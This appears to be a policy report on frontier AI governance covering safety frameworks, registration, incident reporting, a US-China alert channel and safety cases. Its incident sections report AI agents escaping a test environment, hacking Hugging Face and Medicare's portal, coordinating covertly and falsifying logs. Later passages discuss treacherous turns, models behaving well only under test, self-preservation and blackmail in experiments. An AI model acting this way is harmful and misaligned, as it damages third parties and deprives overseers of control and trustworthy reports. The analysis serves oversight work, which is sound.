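The laws differ most in who checks the developer's claims. California and New York require developers to explain how they use outside assessors but don't require an audit. Illinois requires annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. New York has instead set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists, to test advanced systems and help DIGIT review frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies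 disclose publicly and will have no access to unreleased models.

A compliance audit can establish only that a company ran the tests its framework describes and that the right executive signed off on the release. A company can still pass if its framework sets the threshold far too high.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it is legally unenforceable.

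| Rules | What the public sees | Outside check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework and transparency reports | No audit required | Yes |
| New York, from 2027 | The same, plus a list of registered companies | State research centre, limited to public material | Yes |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Similar to California | Annual compliance audits from 2028 | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Summaries where necessary | AI Office sees the full documents | Voluntary, but a route to complying with the AI Act |
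| White House accord | No legal duty to publish | External auditor | No |

The accord goes further than the laws of California and New York because it includes an external auditor. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings could replace the auditor or leave the accord, and no court could stop it. The state laws are harder to escape. In New York, if a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

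### Can a developer just rewrite its framework?

The main objection to frameworks is that the developer writes the rules and can change them when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it made its pledge to pause conditional on its lead over competitors. The usual reply is that publication makes such changes visible. Reporters could compare Anthropic's old and new policies and describe what had been removed, which they couldn't have done with an internal memo, but the new policy still took effect.

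Under New York's law, a developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer is also liable for violating its current framework, so it can't publish a strict rule and quietly ignore it.

However, the 30-day deadline lets a company release a model under a loosened limit before publishing the change. Suppose a framework bars the release of any model that takes over a simulated company network in more than one run out of five, and on 1 March a new model succeeds in two out of five. The company could raise the limit to one in two on 2 March, release the model on 3 March, and still meet the deadline by publishing the new framework and a justification on 1 April. On the day of release, a reader might notice that the result exceeded the limit still on the website, but only if the company's summary in the transparency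 report included the number.

The penalty for breaking a framework also gives companies a reason to promise less. National Law Review advises developers that their public commitments should match their testing and release practices. A company can follow this advice by improving its practices or by weakening its commitments, and the second costs less. Vague commitments are also very hard to violate. If the gradings of frameworks show even fewer numerical limits in 2027 than in 2025, this incentive would be a likely reason.

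One drawback of publishing safety frameworks is that when a company weakens its framework and suffers no obvious loss, competitors learn that they can do the same.

On balance, the reply justifies publication but doesn't answer the objection. A company that weakens a published rule faces some bad press and perhaps an uncomfortable meeting with officials, where it would otherwise face no consequences. This might matter a lot to a company that depends on its reputation for safety, but a company without such a reputation has much less to lose. None of the American laws described here sets a minimum level for thresholds.

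### Coverage of the six threats

Neither published safety frameworks nor model registration is graded "prevents", because both only provide information that someone else must act on. The grades for registration assume a register of models and training runs like the one proposed in Beijing.

| Threat model | Published framework | Registration | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Informs | Informs | Outsiders can see which safeguards to expect, and officials know whose models to check |
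| Accident | Misses | Misses | Both concentrate on severe risks and very large models |
| Active loss of control | Informs | Informs | Officials learn which systems exist, if developers report them |
| Gradual loss of control | Misses | Misses | The harm comes from how institutions use AI |
| Runaway AI research | Informs | Informs | Useful only if internal models count |
| Concentration of power | Misses | Informs | A register can show who owns and controls a large model |

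The legal definition of catastrophic risk explains several of these grades. Under the RAISE Act, it means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or something like a crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. This excludes a hospital agent that invents test results for one patient at a time and a ministry that hands over its decisions to AI over fifteen years, because neither involves a single incident on that scale.

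The American laws help guard against runaway research by making developers account for internal use, which tests before a public release cannot do. But quarterly summaries are slow compared with AI progress. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and others have found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. In New York, a new internal model could go unmentioned for up to about that long. The law also requires summaries only of assessments that a company has made, so a company that did few assessments would have little to report.

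Concentration of power is the one threat for which registration is more useful than a framework. New York's register alone gives officials almost no information about misuse or loss of control, but it does record owners. A privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more. A publicly traded developer must name only those with 50% or more, so most would have nobody to name, even if a founder controlled most of the votes through special shares.

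A register would help least if the government were the threat, because it would give officials who wanted to take over the most powerful systems a list of who has them. The RAISE Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a head of government used a valid legal order to replace reluctant officers with obedient AI systems, the developer would therefore have nothing to report under the Act.

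## Reporting incidents

Frameworks and registers show outsiders what a developer intends to do and which models it has, while incident reports show what went wrong. The reports can also cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Pre-release tests find only the dangers that someone thought to test for, whereas a reporting system can pick up harms that no regulator had listed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Californian lawmakers drew on, makes this argument and adds that reporting costs companies little because they bear a cost only when something happens. This slightly understates the cost, since a company must also monitor its systems closely enough to notice incidents.

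### From an event to a safer system

Casper and Mindermann compare shared incident reporting for AI with the way competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. Suppose an airliner's flight controls jam for ten seconds over the Atlantic, but the pilots regain control and everyone lands safely. The pilots notice the fault and the flight recorder stores it, so detection is nearly automatic. The event is reportable because American rules cover some malfunctions that harm nobody, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which neither runs nor regulates airlines. The NTSB establishes the cause and publishes a report. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, then orders every airline that flies the same model to repair the part.

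Reporting an aviation incident makes the next flight safer only if every step in the process works, and for AI most of the steps are weak. A pilot notices a jammed control at once, but a developer may run billions of sessions with AI agents, and nobody reads most of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of failures in AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It also finds no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

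Investigation is even weaker. Public databases hold many cases, such as a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet, but they have no equivalent of aviation's investigators, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The databases rely heavily on press coverage and reports from the public.

Aviation also makes it fairly safe to report. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up an argument by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis that the EU should separate reporting from liability, as aviation does, and set up independent investigators. When operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, in its *Serious incident reporting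 under the EU AI Act*. Company lawyers will probably advise against reports the law doesn't require until they have seen a few companies report without harm.

### What counts, and how fast

The laws differ on what a developer must report. The EU has two separate reporting duties, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. One covers high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, and the other covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The code of practice describes the second duty in detail.

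| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Excluded |
| EU code of practice, most advanced models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, up to 15 for the rest | Mostly excluded, but a breach can count without injuries |
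| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only the deception clause |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Same as California |

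The definitions and the deadlines for high-risk systems come from Sidhu and colleagues, and Infobae reported the 72-hour figure for New York. The figures for the code come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) and BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

California's definition leaves out some alarming events. A developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's parameters until the theft led to a death or injury. It would also not have to report a model that escaped its control and hurt nobody, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The clause on catastrophic risk sets about the same threshold as New York's law, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Legislature.

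The deception clause is the only part of California's definition that, like aviation's rules, requires a report even if no one has been harmed. It exempts deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, which makes sense because otherwise every test that elicited deception would count as an incident.

The reporting deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident (Counsel Stack). Under the EU code, a developer must report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A developer in California could spend weeks confirming what happened and argue that it had not yet discovered the incident. Signatories of the code have to report first and investigate afterwards, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

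Requiring reports of every near miss would also create problems. Sidhu and colleagues ask where a near miss begins, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. An office that received a report each time an agent ran into a blocked website would soon stop reading the reports. Aviation rules list the malfunctions that must be reported, and regulators could write a similar list for AI, starting with any unauthorised access to an outsider's computer.

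No one knows yet how well the American laws work. California lets members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents (*SB 53*). Its first annual report on the incidents that officials have reviewed is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). They also falsified logs to try to hide their actions, according to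 VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood publish reports | 46 |

The victim disclosed the breach publicly before OpenAI, the developer, knew that its agents were responsible. Most reporting laws put the duty to report on the developer, and OpenAI had nothing to report for the first nine days. It acknowledged the breach before the end of July, and a 15-day deadline starting on 20 July would not have expired until 4 August. A legal deadline would therefore not have brought the first notice forward.

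It is also unclear whether California's definition covers the attack. Nobody died or was injured, but the deception clause could apply if OpenAI relied on the falsified logs for monitoring, since the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. Someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

A system for reporting incidents to a capable office might have saved a few days. On 16 July the office could have asked every large developer to check whether its agents had contacted Hugging Face that week. It could also have demanded the logs, whereas METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI cooperated well in this case, but a company with more to hide might have published much less. The reports came out 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack, comfortably within the EU code's limit.

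### The Medicare breach

The second case began before the first but came to light later. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent hacked in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out, in order, the emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament that show what happened next.

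| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, early morning | The agent gets into the portal (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
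| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected mainly to the delay. OpenAI said it spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

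None of the laws in the table would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The breach killed or injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and involved no known deception of OpenAI itself. It might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, but the report would go to the EU, not Australia.

If Australia had had its own reporting law covering any unauthorised access by an AI agent, a 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by 14 days, and a 72-hour deadline by 26 days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to review billions of past training and evaluation runs. A duty to review agents' logs, say weekly, would have saved much more time than a duty to report.

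The Australian government was also slow to handle the report. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox that takes security tips from the public, and its email sat there for almost 36 hours. The warning then took more than a week to reach the officials responsible for national cybersecurity. A dedicated office with a phone number and someone on duty would have prevented most of this delay, and it would cost a government very little. Albanese said that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

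The Medicare breach came about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had caught it in June, it might have tightened its controls on internet access before the July test, though the two incidents may have had different technical causes. The company's records contained a warning that nobody read in time. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI committed a crime, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Other developers that find a breach in their own logs will know that they could face the same criminal question.

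### How much a warning is worth

Much of the case for incident reporting rests on warning shots, which are harmful but survivable events that reveal a danger before a catastrophe and prompt action. For a warning shot to avert a catastrophe, a precursor has to occur, someone has to report it, and the response has to be good enough. The chance of all three is

benefit = P(precursor) × P(reported, if it occurs) × P(response suffices, if reported).

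The figures below are purely illustrative.

| Scenario | Precursor occurs | Someone reports it | Response suffices | Catastrophe averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 30% | 9% |
| Perfect reporting | 60% | 100% | 30% | 18% |
| Better response | 60% | 50% | 60% | 18% |
| Both improvements | 60% | 100% | 60% | 36% |
| Both, but precursors are rare | 10% | 100% | 60% | 6% |

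The three factors multiply, so a reporting law can at most double the benefit in this example, even if every company obeys it. Doubling the quality of the response would also double it. If dangerous systems rarely give a warning, the chance is still lower than at the start, even with both improvements.

Several precursors would make it more likely that at least one is reported. If each of four had an independent 50% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. But the chances are probably not independent, because a monitoring system that misses one agent's break-in will tend to miss similar ones.

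A report also has to arrive in time. 83 days passed before OpenAI told Australia. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling about every four months, that length grew by about 60% over those days, so a fix designed for the June model could already have been too weak for the September one.

The response is the hardest factor to estimate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that after an emergency, governments must install robust solutions rather than "shallow, local patches". Australia's decision to move the Medicare statistics to a better protected site is sensible, but it is a patch. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, which is not long to redesign how a company contains its agents.

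### Would active loss of control give a warning?

The first factor matters most for active loss of control, because humans might not recover from the final event. There are good reasons to expect precursors. AI systems improve step by step, so a model that can almost escape oversight should exist before one that can. Developers and their customers run millions of sessions, so even a rare tendency has many chances to appear. A less capable model is also likely to misjudge its chances and act too early. Casper and Mindermann report that, under specific circumstances in controlled experiments, models have already tried to preserve themselves, copy themselves out of their environment and use blackmail. They describe such behaviour as a possible early warning.

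If a more capable model wanted to escape oversight and understood that its developer would retrain it after a failed attempt, its best plan would be to behave well until it was likely to succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In that case, a record without incidents would not show whether the model was safe or waiting for a chance to escape.

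Developers could also train the warnings away, just as training can produce a model that behaves well only in tests. Casper and Mindermann describe this risk for the written reasoning of language models, which can become misleading when developers train against what it reveals. And if AI systems were doing most of the research, the first competent attempt might come only weeks after the first clumsy one.

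A lot depends on whether models develop a tendency to resist oversight before they can judge when resistance would succeed. If they do, there will be failed attempts to learn from. The incidents of 2026 only partly fit this picture. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and the Medicare agent was looking for statistics. These agents pursued their tasks recklessly, but there is little sign that they were trying to escape control.

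Reckless behaviour of this kind gives warnings, and several came within one summer. Governments can count much less on a warning from a model that resists control deliberately and patiently. Reporting helps with reckless behaviour, but a government that waits for an incident before acting on deliberate resistance could act too late.

### Agreements for emergencies

Incident reports are of little use without a plan for responding to them. In Venice in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists proposed emergency preparedness agreements between states that would be in place no matter how soon advanced AI arrives. An international body would bring together the states' safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration and tripwires, which are conditions that set off a response. Experts and authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency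 plans. The statement doesn't specify what the plans should contain or who could order a developer to stop.

*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, had been more specific a year earlier. It proposed an international consortium that would run an emergency system with a way to detect trouble, an alarm that quickly reaches the right officials, and a "kill switch" that lets regulators halt development and deployment. Regulators would hold drills and measure how long it took to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. Drills are a good idea even without a consortium, since a single government could hold one with a single developer. Judging by the Medicare emails, a drill would probably turn up embarrassing but easily fixed problems, such as an inbox that staff check once a day.

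China already has a general emergency framework that it could apply to AI. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into phases of prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for early risk warning and emergency response systems for AI. Much of the technical work on applying these phases to AI remains undone.

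### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A channel for AI incidents between the United States and China has come closer to existing than any other emergency agreement. The idea goes back to a 2023 meeting of the two presidents in Woodside, California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as a theoretical concern and preferred to discuss export controls. Later that year, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

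Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel and a regular dialogue.

The main purpose of reporting incidents to other governments would be to prevent misunderstandings. Suppose American agents under test broke into the network of a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A prompt call from Washington could explain what had happened, but only if Washington knew about the break-in. If the delays were the same as in the Medicare case, the developer would not tell Washington until nearly three months afterward.

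For this reason, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its biggest developers to report incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. The United States has state reporting laws but no comparable federal requirement, and California's Office of Emergency Services is unlikely to contact Beijing. Triolo expects an agent's unauthorised access to websites to be a likely trigger for a report, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, neither of the two cases above would have led to a call if it had involved China.

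Each side also has reasons to withhold incident reports. A notification reveals what a country's models can do and how badly its companies contain them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent afterwards announced a separate agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). It is unclear whether the channel has started to operate, what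 counts as an incident, and who is at each end. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Coverage of the six threats

The grades assume a reporting duty that covers near misses, which would be wider than California's.

| Threat model | Grade | Main reason |
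|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Informs | One developer's report can help others block the same method |
| Accident | Informs | Accidents recur, so a report about one can help prevent the next |
| Active loss of control | Informs | Useful if there are precursors and the developer notices them |
| Gradual loss of control | Misses | No single event to report |
| Runaway AI research | Misses | Fast progress is not an incident |
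| Concentration of power | Misses | Those responsible would have to report themselves |

Incident reporting is the first measure so far that covers accidents, and it suits them better than any other threat. If a hospital's AI agent invents a test result, the same model is probably making similar mistakes in other hospitals, and a report lets those hospitals check. Nobody involved has much reason to hide a danger they didn't intend, apart from the fear of a lawsuit. The EU's rules for high-risk systems might cover the case, but only once a patient had suffered serious harm. By then the agent could have invented hundreds of results that happened to hurt nobody.

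Incident reports let AI developers warn each other about misuse, much as banks warn each other about new kinds of fraud. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models, which allowed other developers to look for the same pattern. Reporting helps most against repeated crimes, because a single attack with a biological weapon might leave no time to learn from it.

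The grade for runaway research is harsh but probably fair. A developer would have to report an AI system that sabotaged its overseers during the research, but no reporting rule would apply if every system behaved and the research simply went too fast for anyone to check. Gradual loss of control poses a similar problem, because a ministry that hands its regulations over to AI one step at a time never has a single incident that an official could report.

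## Safety cases and the burden of proof

In a safety case, a developer argues in advance that a system is acceptably safe, whereas developers learn from incident reports only after a system has misbehaved. If an authority must accept the argument before the developer may go ahead, the developer carries the burden of proof and may not proceed when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Medicines and vitamin pills

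In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show the regulator that it is safe and effective. A company that sells vitamin pills can usually keep selling them until the regulator shows that they are dangerous. So if scientists know equally little about the two products, usually only the vitamins can be sold.

Like vitamins, most AI models can be released without the government's permission. California and New York make large developers publish how they manage severe risks, but don't require approval before release. A draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October 2026 would also leave the burden of proof with the government. The government could block a model only if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.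 Agencies could not block a model on their own, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to stop the release, according to Dagens PS's *Kravet från Anthropic*.

Inconclusive evidence is common in this field, so the burden of proof would often decide whether a model is released. Suppose a law banned any model that doubled a novice's chance of success in a virology laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out such an effect, so the models would go on sale if a regulator had to prove danger, but stay inside the company if the developer had to prove safety.

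Placing the burden of proof on developers would delay some harmless models and whatever benefits they would bring. Regulators would also have to judge long technical arguments case by case, which is less predictable than checking a fixed rule and leaves more room for favouritism. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) weighs these drawbacks and still supports safety cases for the riskiest systems, because rules would quickly go out of date, developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and the few companies involved can afford the work.

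### From reactors and railways to AI

Suppose a railway wants to run driverless trains through a city tunnel. Its main claim is that they will be at least as safe as trains with drivers. The sub-claims might be that a train stops for any obstacle, that its doors stay shut while it moves, and that the control room can halt every train. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as brake tests. The case also has assumptions, for example that trains stay below 80 km/h and that nobody can walk into the tunnel. If the railway later raises the speed limit, it needs a new case.

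Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by following detailed design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could obey every rule without thinking about the safety of the whole system. In nuclear power and rail, regulators now often have to approve a safety case before they grant a licence. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

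A safety case also has to justify the developer's thresholds, while an audit of whether the developer follows its own framework does not. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the goal at less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Their hypothetical developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and must write a new safety case once the model has improved by more than that.

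### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | Why the AI system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
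| Control | The robber is in jail | Restrictions stop it from causing one |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It could cause one but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security firm vouches for it | A credible AI adviser judges it safe |

Inability arguments are the easiest to make because developers already test for dangerous capabilities. They no longer hold once a model has those capabilities. This has already happened with hacking, so a safety case for GPT-6 Astra would have to rely on restrictions or on the model's good behaviour.

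The other arguments are much less developed. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no well-established methods supported them. Trustworthiness is particularly hard to show because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Arguments from deference face the same problem, because the developer first has to show that the adviser is trustworthy.

A developer could also argue by comparison, showing that its new model is hardly more dangerous than one already on sale. The European rail authorities accept comparison as one way to show that a risk is tolerable. But small increases in risk compound. If a model has ten successors, each 10% riskier than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

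### A case about a novice and a weapon

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a chatbot through its website for one year. It claims that the chatbot will not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon during that year. This is an inability argument, so it can follow the five sub-claims that Clymer and colleagues set out. The evidence below is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be false |
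|---|---|---|
| A model that fails the company's substitute tasks could not give significant help | Biologists listed what novices lack and designed a task for each gap | The list left out a gap |
| The chatbot fails the tasks, even after extra training on them | It answers 31% of the questions correctly, and the limit is 50% | There were too few questions |
| The extra training brings out all of the chatbot's relevant ability | The same method recovered a skill that testers had hidden in a similar model | A different method would work better, or the chatbot holds back |
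| The chatbot stays this weak all year | The 19-point margin, and a new test every three months | A new tool makes it much more capable |
| The testers are as resourceful as the people who might misuse the chatbot | They found nine of the ten tricks that outsiders later used on the previous model | Thousands of users try things that thirty testers didn't |

The case also assumes that the company keeps the model's parameters secret. If someone stole them, the thief could keep training the model, and the fourth sub-claim would lose most of its support.

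The claim depends on all five sub-claims being true. If each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Adding more sub-claims with the same likelihood would lower that chance further.

| Number of premises | Each 95% likely | Each 99% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

The remaining 23% is the chance that at least one premise is false, not the chance of a catastrophe. If a premise is false, the argument no longer supports the claim, but the chatbot might still be harmless, or nobody might try to misuse it. Whether the premises are independent matters less than it seems, because if each of the five is 95% likely, the chance that all of them hold is between 75% and 95%, however they are related.

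Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use. To be 99.9% confident in this argument, the company would have to be about 99.98% sure of each premise, and nobody can be that sure how a team of testers compares with unknown criminals.

The company could strengthen its case by also arguing that its safeguards would stop a novice even if the chatbot had the knowledge. If this second argument were also 77% likely to hold, and independent of the first, the chance that at least one holds would be about 95%. But the two arguments probably share a premise, such as that the testers are resourceful enough, since the same team would test the safeguards. If each argument has five premises and they share one, the chance falls to about 92%.

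### Which documents ask for safety cases

The IDAIS Venice statement places the strongest burden of proof on developers. Under its Safety Assurance Framework, they must demonstrate to their national authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those in the IDAIS Beijing statement. Limited testing may be enough for models below early warning thresholds. Above those thresholds, the developer should submit a "high-confidence safety case" with a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. For the most advanced systems, the safety case should also cover the company's internal incentives. The IDAIS Shanghai statement again asks developers for safety cases before deployment.

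The framework does not specify how much confidence is enough. Scientists also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so it might be impossible to write an analysis that convinces all of them. In practice, an official would have to decide which scientists to listen to.

The two Singapore texts ask researchers to help make safety cases possible, but do not say that a developer without a convincing case must stop. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* only describes safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which criticises how AI researchers have adapted the idea, the Singapore Consensus and the Report take their definitions of a safety case from Clymer and Buhl. The agreement on what a safety case is therefore goes back largely to two papers from 2024.

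The summit declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi leave out safety cases. The companies in Seoul came closest to requiring them, because their promise to hold back models with intolerable risks puts the burden of proof on the developer, although the developer also judges whether it has met that burden.

### Safety cases in practice

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, helped make safety cases usable for developers. In 2024, it and the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, an example argument that an AI system lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The template identifies ways an attacker could cause harm, derives safe substitute tasks to test for them, and links the results to the main claim. Anthropic used the institute's definition of a safety case in its own sketches, and noted that a full case could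 easily run to hundreds of pages.

Google DeepMind went further and published a safety case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the skills to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers then spent about one day a week on the case for three months and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

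Reviewers praised DeepMind's safety case as unusually explicit but found large gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. They could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only research. The case relied on the models lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers pointed out that DeepMind was working to add some of them because they are useful in products.

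The reviewers also disputed a central premise, that only someone highly skilled at hiding their actions could cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. They cited two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

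OpenAI moved towards safety cases after the attack on Hugging Face. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 29 September it published guidelines asking developers to prepare a structured safety argument before each frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the argument in their performance reviews.

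OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines do not cover the release of models or their use inside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

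OpenAI resumed training its most capable models two days later, on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Two days is too short to write a serious safety case, so OpenAI had either done much of the work already or restarted without one. Later that month, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. A safety case that relied on the system before the review would have contained a premise its writers didn't know was false.

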